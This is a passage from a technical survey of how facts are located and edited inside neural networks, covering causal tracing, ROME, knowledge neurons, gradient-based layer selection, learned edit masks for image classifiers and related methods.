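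A clean state restored in an early layer changes the input to all the MLP layers above it, so its effect may depend on what they compute. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored the state but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such pattern. It seems that the middle MLP layers turn a clean representation of the subject into something the model uses for the answer, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers.

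Based on these results, they proposed the localised-fact hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when the model processes the last token of a subject's name, MLP layers at middle depth receive a vector that identifies the subject and output memorised properties of it. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They cited a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which changing the order of the layers had very little effect on the model's behaviour. This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the hypothesis, because Hase and colleagues cite other work in which rearranging a transformer's layers greatly damaged its performance. If order matters that much, storing a fact in layer 20 may not be equivalent to storing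 it in layer 12, since the layers in between would have to work without it.

Some facts also don't follow the average pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame", which suggests that the model guessed from the French title.

### Carrying, computing and storing

Discussions of causal tracing often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a state carries information, that a layer computes it, and that a weight matrix stores it.

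Restoring a state tests only whether it carries information that helps the model answer, which need not be the answer itself. A clean state at "le" in layer 2 could carry the information that the text is about the Space Needle, and later layers could then supply "Seattle". The answer may also be present before the traced layer. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into word probabilities after each layer. For "The Space Needle is located in downtown", tracing pointed to layer 18, but "Seattle" was among the ten most probable tokens by layer 3. This early appearance probably came from an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", since it disappeared when the prompt was reworded to end differently.

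Severing the MLP layers is better evidence about computation, because it removes what those layers contribute while leaving the clean state in place. It shows that the model depends on their output, but the layers could be recognising the subject rather than recalling its city.

Neither test changes a weight, so neither shows where the fact is stored. A matrix's output depends on its input as well as its entries, and many other matrices help produce that input. Editing a matrix comes closer to testing where the fact is stored, but a successful edit shows only that the matrix can hold a new fact, and the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

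In one example from Benz and colleagues, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". The first sign of this answer appeared at layer 39, where "Cape", probably from Cape Town, entered the ten most probable tokens. After they used ROME at layer 17 to replace South Africa with Germany, "Germany" was already the most probable token at layer 24, 15 layers before the first sign of the original answer. If the edit had simply replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit overrode the old fact by a different route.

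### Editing at every layer and token

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by making ROME edits at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. ROME normally changes how a down-projection matrix responds to the vector it receives at the subject's last token. For this test, they also used the vectors at other tokens, and they measured the generalisation and locality of each edit.

Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. Generalisation was best at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peaks at layer 15 for single states and layer 17 for MLP outputs. After edits to attention in the late layers, the model tended to repeat the new answer without applying it more widely.

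The sweep is good evidence for the choice of token, since tracing had identified the same token before any editing, but it is weaker evidence for the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues point out that it compares the results of edits with traces, both averaged over many facts. The two averages can peak in the same region even if the trace of a particular fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing that fact. They then tested whether it does, one fact at a time.

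### How the set-up affects a trace

The noise must be strong enough to remove the answer. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. At one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure indirect effects. Uniform noise and noise matched to the distribution of the token vectors produced smaller effects that were still large enough for tracing. The effects remained concentrated at the last subject token even when they also corrupted the token after the subject.

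The number of layers restored together, or window size, has a strong influence on how localised a fact appears. In Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restoring one MLP layer of GPT-2 XL at a time gave only a weak peak around layer 15. Restoring several together raised the peak well above the sum of their separate effects:

| Layers restored together | Peak compared with the sum of single-layer effects |
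|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

Several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone, or a window of clean outputs may stop corrupted information from passing through. Either way, a peak "at layer 17" from a ten-layer window reflects the joint effect of all ten layers.

The method of corruption matters even more. A researcher can either add noise or replace the subject with a similar one, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts. The MLP effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was hard to see with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects.

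Zhang and Nanda favor the explanation that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, which can disrupt its internal workings as well as hide the subject. They found some evidence for this in a simpler task, where a smaller GPT-2 model had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. The attention heads that copy the name normally gave the right name 58% of their attention. Under noise, they gave it 26% and the wrong name 21%. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects where possible, but they do not conclude that the peaks found with noise are not real. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

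The two methods also measure slightly different things. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so restoring a state that carries only this information has no effect. Noise can hide this information along with everything else about the subject.

Researchers must also choose whether to score the answer by its probability or by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. With swapped subjects, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. The last subject token therefore stands out less under logit difference, and with noise it doesn't stand out at all.

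Probability also cannot fall below zero. In the Space Needle trace, the probability of "Seattle" has already fallen to 0.001, so restoring a state that works against the right answer can lower it by at most 0.001. That effect would be almost invisible in the probability but could still show up in a logit difference.

Even the wording of the prompt can move the peak. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, a second wording moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but they fit the other evidence that tracing can identify a region of the network more reliably than a single layer.

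One safeguard is to choose layers on one set of facts and test them on another. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. It adds noise of the usual strength and measures the effect with the logit difference.

### Other architectures

Meng and colleagues found the same site in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In these models, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at the last subject token. The researchers suggested that this happens because a model with fewer layers has to combine the words of a name within a layer or two.

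Early attention was even more prominent in some later models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoration pointed to the early MLP layers. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention also had a large effect. In the smaller of these models, which they studied most closely, this effect was greater than that of restoring the MLP layers.

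Choe and colleagues got a different result when they severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated, in one model from each family. Severing MLP layers removed between 70% and 89% of the restoration effect in all four models, while severing attention layers removed about 8% in the Qwen model and nothing in the DeepSeek model. They attribute the small effect of severing attention to information bypassing the blocked layer. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Doing this to early attention layers in Qwen models substantially reduced the share of predicted words related to the subject, but one LLaMA model showed the same pattern and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

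They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention, and suggest that editing methods should target it. But blocking attention would also damage recall if attention assembled the subject's name for the MLP layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) later gave another reason for caution, because its edits to the MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the new answer for all 500 CounterFact facts.

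Mamba is a harder test of the hypothesis because it has neither attention nor MLP layers. Each block has one path that brings in information from earlier tokens and another that acts as a gate. The block multiplies their outputs and passes the result through an output matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced 400 facts in a 2.8-billion-parameter version. It swapped subjects instead of adding noise, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about the athlete's sport.

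They again found large effects in the middle layers at the last subject token and in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. But no component had strong effects only at the subject, the way MLP layers do in a transformer. The path from earlier tokens mattered mainly at the end of the prompt. The gate's effects were weak everywhere, though stronger at the subject. In the severing test, cutting off the block's whole output did the most damage at both sites.

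Tracing alone therefore did not show which matrix to edit. The gate looked most like an MLP layer, since its effects were concentrated at the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on each of three matrices in every layer, using 2,000 CounterFact facts. All three gave high scores over a range of early and middle layers, but the gate matrix failed suddenly at some middle layers. The output matrix worked best overall.

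A model of any architecture that reads text from left to right may recall facts about a subject at the end of the subject's name, because that is the first point at which it can recognise the subject.

Masked diffusion models can be used to test that explanation. They start with an answer made of mask tokens and fill these in over several steps, and every position can use information from every other, including those to its right. Park and Jo paired two such models with left-to-right models of similar size. They compared LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, with LLaMA-3, and Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5, with Qwen2.5 itself.

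Both diffusion models had the familiar site in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Results from two other methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero, closely matched this. Dream may have inherited the site from Qwen, but LLaDA had no left-to-right model to inherit it from, so left-to-right reading can't be the whole explanation. Left-to-right reading may still strengthen the pattern, because among facts that the paired models knew with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

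Edits also worked best at the last subject token in both diffusion models. Tracing results and edit success matched less consistently across layers. The correlation between the two rankings of layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing peaked at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% at the last subject token. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits in them directly.

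### Longer answers in masked diffusion models

Finding a good location did not guarantee that the edit would work. About 98% of the new answers in CounterFact are a single token for LLaDA, so Park and Jo built another test from a collection of facts with longer answers, using 200 facts for each answer length. They edited the models with a version of MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several MLP layers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model produced the whole new answer. The corrected columns give the results after a change to the method.

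| Tokens in answer | LLaMA | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

This happened because the edit was optimized only to make every token of the answer likely while all of them were masked. During generation, the model fills in some tokens before others, so it has to predict the rest from a partly filled answer, which the optimization never covered. An edit meant to produce "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", could give "dance" or "trit" instead.

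To check this explanation, Park and Jo took edits after which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the fully masked answer, then filled in one correct token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on answer length, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong.

Their correction includes partly filled answers, chosen at random, when computing the edit. The edited layers and the rule for updating the weights stay the same. The corrected method also uses more optimisation steps, but these explain only a small part of the gain. With the extra steps alone, LLaDA's success on four-token answers reached 39%, compared with 73% for the full correction.

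## Locating parameters with gradients and learned masks

Causal tracing restores the whole state of a token, so at best it identifies a layer. A single down-projection matrix in GPT-2 XL contains about ten million weights. The gradient has an entry for each weight, which allows a much finer choice of what to edit.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the individual neurons that a language model uses to recall a fact. A neuron here is one entry of f(W_up · x), the long vector between the two matrices of an MLP layer. The down-projection matrix has one column for each neuron. The layer multiplies each column by its neuron's value, called the activation, and adds the results to the residual stream.

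The model was a 12-layer version of BERT, which fills in blanks in a text. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", let P be the probability of "Dublin". The gradient of P with respect to a neuron's activation measures the neuron's influence only for very small changes in that activation. If P has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even if removing the neuron would make P fall sharply.

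Integrated gradients, a general method for explaining a network's output, deals with this by raising the activation from zero to its actual value and adding up the gradients along the way:

attribution = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's actual activation, P(αw) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is held at a fraction α of that value, and P′ is the rate at which this probability changes with the activation. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. When only one neuron varies, the exact integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer falls when that neuron is set to zero.

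A neuron can score highly because it handles grammar or a particular wording. To filter these out, the researchers wrote each fact in several ways, using an average of almost nine templates for each of 34 relations. For each prompt, they selected the neurons whose scores exceeded 20% of the highest score, then kept only those selected in more than a set share of the fact's prompts. The share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

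Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. Causal tracing of GPT models identified middle layers instead, but it did so at the subject's last token, whereas Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer.

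Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29.0% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.2%. When neurons were chosen only for their strong activation, setting them to zero reduced the probability by 1.5%, and doubling them reduced it by 1.3%. The 29.0% fall is partly expected, because the attribution score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of switching a neuron off. The rise is better evidence, because the selection never involved activations above their normal values.

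The neurons were less useful for editing. To replace one answer with another, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's column and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to randomly chosen neurons never succeeded, so the choice of neurons mattered.

### Facts or word patterns?

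Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. Their prompts had a blank before a noun, as in "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is correct and "that" is wrong. The search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every combination of a plural word and a noun that they tested, and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that".

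When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, other plural words such as "several" and "both" also became less likely, although the search for the neuron had not used them. "Scattered" became less likely too. It can grammatically precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often before plurals, so the effect suggests that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. The researchers conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use that fit neither grammatical nor factual categories.

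The "scattered" result is about a grammar neuron, so it doesn't directly show what the neurons for Dublin respond to. But it points to a weakness in the filter. Comparing paraphrases removes neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt but keeps those that respond to anything the prompts share, including the subject's name and the words people typically use to state the relation.

Dai and colleagues' evidence on this point has the same weakness. They collected web sentences containing both "Dublin" and "Ireland" and measured how strongly each activated the neurons for the fact. A sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" gave an average activation of 6.36, while one that called it only Ireland's "famed city" gave −0.30. They take this as a sign that the neurons respond to the fact itself, but the word "capital" appears in their highest-scoring sentences and not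 in their lowest-scoring ones, so a neuron that responded to this word would produce the same ranking.

Niu and colleagues also object that the effects are too small to support the claim that these neurons store knowledge. Editing the neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammar tests. For facts, they cite a 2023 evaluation in which the method's success rate ranged from 1.7% to 47.9%, depending on the model and the test set. These results are strong evidence against knowledge neurons as an editing method but weaker evidence about storage, since four neurons out of 36,864 could hold part of a fact while many others hold the rest.

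### Choosing a layer with gradients

Most later methods for language models edit a whole matrix, so they only need to choose a layer. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) first asked whether each fact needs its own layer. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to edit every fact at every layer of three language models. They then compared the results at each fact's best layer with those at the layer that worked best on average.

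Editing a single fixed layer worked almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL reached 98.7% success with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact, while Gemma3-12B reached 100% both ways. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where Gemma3-12B scored 85.4% with the fixed layer and 93.0% with the best. A layer chosen using a tenth of a dataset also worked well on the rest, and mostly the same layers worked well across datasets. These layers were at different depths in different models, so a layer chosen for one model does not carry over to another.

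Trying every layer is slow. Datta and colleagues therefore proposed Layer Gradient Analysis, which predicts the best layer without making any edits:

score(L) = Σ g_old(L) · g_new(L)

For each fact in a small sample, g_old(L) is the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to the weights of layer L, and g_new(L) is the same gradient for the new answer. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If a layer had only two weights, with gradients of (3, 1) for "Seattle" and (2, 1) for "Paris", the dot product would be 7. If the gradient for "Paris" were (−1, 2) instead, it would be −1. The method sums these products over the sample and uses the layer with the highest total for all later edits.

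The score is high when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. This seems an odd condition for an edit, because a small gradient step towards "Paris" in such a layer also makes "Seattle" more likely. Datta and colleagues interpret the score as measuring how strongly a layer links the model's existing knowledge with the new target. Both answers are cities, so the gradients may agree in layers that handle this type of answer.

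A comparison with random layers supports the method well. The table shows zsRE results in percent, first for the average of three random layers and then for the layer chosen by gradients.

| Model | Success | Generalisation to paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 → 98.5 | 59.2 → 81.5 | 97.0 → 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8 → 96.3 | 81.2 → 89.9 | 98.9 → 99.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 → 95.4 | 76.9 → 88.0 | 79.9 → 77.4 |

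The choice of layer affected generalisation most consistently, improving it by 9 to 22 percentage points. In LLaMA2-7B, success was almost as high at random layers as at the chosen ones.

Across three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen by Layer Gradient Analysis improved the overall score by an average of 1.9% over those chosen by causal tracing. The improvement over SaLEM, an earlier gradient method, was 29.4%. The main benefit is speed. Layer Gradient Analysis ran between 30 and 60 times faster than a search through every layer, while causal tracing sometimes took about as long as that search.

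*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that different facts are stored in different layers. For each fact, the method picks the layer whose neurons have the strongest combined activation, measured by the length of the vector f(W_up · x), and edits that layer and its two neighbours. The results on fixed layers suggest that choosing a layer for each fact usually helps little. Activation strength was also a poor guide in the BERT experiments, although they used it to select neurons instead of layers.

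### Training a network to choose the mask

All of these scores describe the original network. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradient changes after each one, so the weights that matter most at the start may not be the ones that produce a good edit. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their mask network on the results of complete edits.

To narrow the search, they first fine-tuned three consecutive MLP layers at a time, from layers 1–3 up to layers 10–12, on 100 of the misclassified volleyball pictures, and did the same with the attention layers. Editing attention harmed locality. MLP layers 8 to 10 gave the best combination of generalisation and locality, so all later experiments used these layers. This choice was based on one kind of error in one model, and the same volleyball pictures later formed part of the benchmark.

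Even these three layers contain about 14 million weights. To reduce the number of decisions, each mask entry controls either all the weights leading into one neuron or all the weights leading out of it. With 3,072 neurons in each layer, the mask has 18,432 entries, each covering 768 weights.

The mask network receives features of a picture from the original classifier and outputs a value for each entry. Training on one picture takes three steps:

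1. The mask network produces a mask m for the picture.
2. The inner loop edits the classifier with five steps of gradient descent, changing only the weights that the mask selects.
3. The outer loop measures how well the edited classifier handles the picture, adds a penalty for the size of the mask, and adjusts the mask network to reduce the total.

In the notation used for edits earlier, the outer loop minimises

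loss(θ_old + m ⊙ Δ) + λ · (number of ones in m)

where Δ is the change computed by the inner loop and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from this penalty, only success on the edited picture counts. Nothing in the formula tests whether the edit corrects similar pictures or leaves unrelated ones alone. Yang and colleagues rely on the small size of the mask to protect unrelated predictions and on the variety of the training pictures to make the masks generalise.

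### Training pairs and smooth masks

Real errors with verified labels are expensive to collect, so the researchers made artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture onto another. They covered a random part of an ordinary 224-by-224-pixel photograph with a square, between 48 and 128 pixels wide, from an unrelated picture. The square hides between 5% and 33% of the photograph and usually changes the classifier's predicted probabilities. The training edit must restore the probabilities for the unaltered photograph, and the loss measures the remaining difference with KL divergence. The original classifier's predictions serve as the targets, so the images need no labels.

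The pasted squares imitate changes in background and surrounding objects, but Yang and colleagues could not explain why masks learned from the squares also work on real errors. Adversarial changes to the pixels took more computation and gave about the same results.

A mask of ones and zeros creates a difficulty for the outer loop. A small change to the mask network usually leaves every entry where it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot improve the network. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each entry with a smooth function of the mask network's raw output r:

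smooth mask entry = 1 / (1 + e^(−10r))

A raw output of 0.3 gives a mask entry of 0.95, and −0.3 gives 0.05, so the entries stay close to one or zero but still respond to small changes. The penalty becomes the sum of the entries. To make an edit, the method makes the mask binary again by setting entries that reach a threshold to one and the rest to zero. The user can raise the threshold to change fewer weights.

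Backpropagating through the whole inner loop and into the mask network takes a lot of memory and computation, so Yang and colleagues split the training into two stages. They first optimised a separate mask directly for each training image, in ten steps, and then trained the mask network to reproduce these masks. Training took about nine hours on one GPU.

### Results on the image benchmark

The benchmark contains 2,354 natural photographs in 16 groups. The smallest group has 49 pictures of umbrellas that the classifier labels as restaurants, and the largest has 410 pictures of jeeps that it labels as half-tracks. The benchmark also has two groups of AI-generated pictures: 860 in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 with stage lighting.

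Most of the methods corrected the edited picture nearly every time, so generalisation and locality are more useful for comparing them. Yang and colleagues varied the threshold so that the mask covered between 12.4% and 0.83% of the network's weights, and plotted the generalisation rate against the locality rate. Smaller masks improved locality but reduced generalisation. No other method in the comparison generalised as well at the same level of locality. The other methods included knowledge neurons, adjusted to select a similar number of weights, and an adaptation of ROME, which did not transfer well from language models to images.

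Changing fewer weights could improve locality wherever those weights are, so these curves alone don't show that the mask network finds the right ones. To test this, the researchers replaced the learned masks with random ones of the same size. The random masks did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that favours changing few weights. They did clearly worse than the learned masks only when the edit changed less than about 1.65% of the network. Only the smallest of the five mask sizes in the main comparison is below that level. For larger masks, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting how many weights the edit changes.

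Yang and colleagues also measured the overlap between masks for different pictures, defined as the number of entries both masks select divided by the number at least one selects. Two random masks that each select 5% of the entries would overlap by about 2.6%. Learned masks of this size overlapped substantially for pictures in the same error group and much less for pictures in different groups. The researchers conclude that the mask network finds the parameters needed to correct each error. The overlap is consistent with that, but a simpler explanation is that pictures in the same group look alike. The mask network receives similar features for them and would produce similar masks even if it had chosen the wrong weights, so the random-mask test is better evidence for the conclusion.

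Averaging the masks from two or three pictures with the same error, and editing on all of them, gave better results than using one picture.

### A test on medical images

An outside test of the learned masks gave much less favourable results. In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the masks with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own method on medical images. X-Edit uses causal tracing to choose three MLP layers for each misclassified image, then calculates a weight change that leaves the layers' responses to a set of correctly classified images almost unchanged. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points, followed by the number of errors corrected.

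| Images | Learned masks | Fine-tuning | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | −3.3, 12 of 14 | −0.9, 14 of 14 | −0.4, 14 of 14 |
| Skin | −28.4, 77 of 93 | −4.0, 93 of 93 | −1.0, 92 of 93 |
| Abdominal organs | +0.1, 3 of 3 | 0.0, 3 of 3 | +0.2, 3 of 3 |
| Retina | −9.3, 27 of 38 | −3.5, 38 of 38 | −0.5, 38 of 38 |
| Liver fibrosis, first task | −33.3, 6 of 11 | −29.8, 11 of 11 | −5.7, 11 of 11 |
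| Liver fibrosis, second task | 0.0, 1 of 8 | −56.7, 8 of 8 | −4.3, 8 of 8 |

In four of the six cases, fine-tuning corrected more errors and did less damage than the learned masks. Unlike the original test, this one puts all the corrections, up to 93, into one model, whereas Yang and colleagues designed their method for one correction at a time. The developers of a competing method also ran the test. However, they trained a new mask network for each dataset, so the poor results are not simply due to using masks learned on everyday photographs.

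### Attention heads in vision transformers

*Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (2025), by Xinyi Huang, Kangfei Zhao and Long-Kai Huang, reports that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more than the MLP layers do. It disputes earlier methods' focus on MLP layers, arguing that they copied the practice from language models.

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own mixture of information from the image patches. The paper's method first identifies the heads most responsible for the wrong prediction and removes the features in them that led to it. It then learns a projection matrix that adjusts the classifier's representation of the image to balance correcting the error against keeping other predictions stable. The paper reports better generalisation and locality than earlier methods for vision transformers.

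The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Yang and colleagues looked for the layers that give the best results when fine-tuned, while Huang, Zhao and Huang looked for the components that most influence a prediction. A component can have a strong influence and still be a poor place to fine-tune, since changing it may also affect many other pictures. The changes also differ in scale. The layer search fine-tuned the attention in three whole layers, whereas the later method removes selected features from selected heads. Sinitsin and colleagues found with ResNet-18 that the best location can depend on the rule for the change.

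The influence of a head also depends on the MLP layers that process its output. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) studied this in video transformers by removing heads and measuring the change in the representation before and after the MLP layer of the same block. After the most important heads were removed, further training without labels partly restored the model's ability to recognise actions and objects, which the paper attributes to the later MLP layers adapting. If image classifiers behave the same way, editing the MLP layers could correct an error that arises in the attention heads. The practical disagreement would remain, since each of the two editing papers recommends its own location as the better one.

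### Edits to the final matrix

A third answer comes from experiments in which language models do the editing. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave language models tools to inspect an image classifier and change any of its weights, but no access to gradients. The models received the classifier's responses to a few pictures, along with the desired labels, and its responses to 64 pictures whose labels should stay the same. In a preliminary study, Anthropic's Claude Opus made more than 90% of its changes in the final matrix, which produces the category scores. The full experiments confirmed this pattern. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had kept the final matrix frozen.

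A typical edit changed two rows of the matrix. To move some pictures from basketball to volleyball, the editor finds a direction d in which their features differ from those of the other pictures. It then adds a multiple β of d to the volleyball row and subtracts the same amount from the basketball row. For a picture with features f, the scores change as follows:

volleyball score: + β (d · f)

basketball score: − β (d · f)

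The edit doesn't change any scores for a picture whose features have no component along d. It works well if the classifier represents the misclassified pictures in a direction that few other pictures share; otherwise it causes side effects.

The preference for the final matrix may partly reflect the rules of the experiment. Each edit could change at most 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite the final matrix of any of the classifiers. A single MLP matrix in the larger vision transformer has about 2.4 million weights, too many to rewrite fully with the eight edits allowed. The editors also had to work out the effect of each change without gradients, which is easiest in the last layer because no other layers come after it.

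Ropinski and Kranz then trained classifiers to be easier to edit at this location. During training, they simulated edits and adjusted the whole network so that the edits would carry over to new pictures of the same concept without affecting other concepts. On a bird dataset, this raised the net score for edits to a vision transformer from 0.50 to 0.74 with GPT-6 Astra as the editor, and from 0.33 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 5.5. In four of the nine settings they tested, ordinary classifiers were already easy to edit and the extra training added little on average. Where it helped, the training had made the final matrix a better place to edit, so a good location depends partly on how the network learned its features.

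## Computing the change to the weights

The edit that moved pictures from the basketball class to the volleyball class added multiples of one direction to two rows of the classifier's final matrix. ROME makes a change of the same form, a column vector times a row vector, to one down-projection matrix of a language model. It calculates both vectors with a formula that treats the matrix as a memory.

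### A weight matrix as a memory

An MLP layer's down-projection matrix W takes an input vector k = f(W_up · x), called a key, and returns an output Wk, called a value. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and a value has 1,600. If the layer stores facts about subjects, the key at the last token of "The Space Needle" identifies the tower, and the value encodes what the model has memorised about it. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention layers.

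Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described memories of this kind in 1972. Suppose the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Multiplying each value by its key, written as a row, and adding up the products gives a matrix that returns every value exactly. But at most 6,400 keys with 6,400 entries can be perpendicular to one another, and a language model produces far more keys than that. The matrix can then only approximate the stored pairs. The best approximation in the least-squares sense minimises

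‖WK − V‖²

where the columns of K are the keys, the columns of V are the values, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. On this view, a fact is a direction that involves all the neurons of a layer at once, whereas the search for knowledge neurons looked for a few that matter individually.

Bau and colleagues were the first to use this view for editing, in 2020, working on image generators. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location in a picture. Each location has a key, which represents what belongs there, and a value, which affects what the generator draws. To grow trees from church towers, the edit gives the key for tower tops a new value that produces a tree. In a post about the work, Bau (2020) showed that after one such edit, a generator of horse pictures drew the horses wearing hats. Bau compared this to changing a program's logic, and earlier work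 to changing single records in a database.

Santurkar and colleagues extended the method to image classifiers, where the desired value is easy to find. The technology news site Synced (2021) describes an edit that makes a classifier treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones. It uses a picture of a car and an altered copy with wooden wheels. The copy supplies the keys at the location of the wheels, and the original supplies the values. After the edit, the later layers receive nearly the same signal for a wooden wheel as for an ordinary one.

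The Space Needle edit has no such pair of inputs, because no ordinary text makes the model produce a value for a Space Needle in Paris, so ROME has to search for the value.

### How ROME finds the key and the value

In a GPT-style model, the key at "Needle" depends on the text before it. Meng and colleagues let the model generate short random texts, put each in front of the subject's name, and average the keys at the last subject token:

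k = average of k(x_j + "The Space Needle") over the prefixes x_j

The reported settings use twenty prefixes, ten with 5 tokens each and ten with 10 tokens each. Without prefixes, the overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL was 86.1 instead of 89.2. Using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference.

The key contains no information about the relation, because the model has processed only the text up to the end of the subject's name. The new value must therefore supply the new city without damaging the model's other answers about the tower.

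ROME finds this value by gradient descent on a vector z, with all the weights frozen. It runs the model on the prompt, replaces the MLP output at the last subject token with z, and adjusts z to reduce

loss(z) = average of −log P("Paris" | x_j + prompt, with z) + β · KL

The first term makes "Paris" likely after each prefix. The KL divergence compares the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" with and without the replacement, so it penalises a z that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. β sets the strength of this penalty. The search takes at most 20 steps.

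The penalty addresses a problem that Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". After constrained fine-tuning edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote about the island as a university campus. The penalty does not fully prevent such errors. When ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The larger GPT-J still wrote about it as a game after the same edit.

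### How ROME inserts the pair

The remaining task is to find a matrix that returns v for the key k and changes the other stored pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖W_new K − V‖² subject to W_new k = v

Meng and colleagues assume that the original matrix W is already the least-squares optimum, which means that it satisfies

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The symbol ᵀ turns columns into rows. The constraint adds a vector of unknowns Λ, known as Lagrange multipliers, to the corresponding equation for the new matrix:

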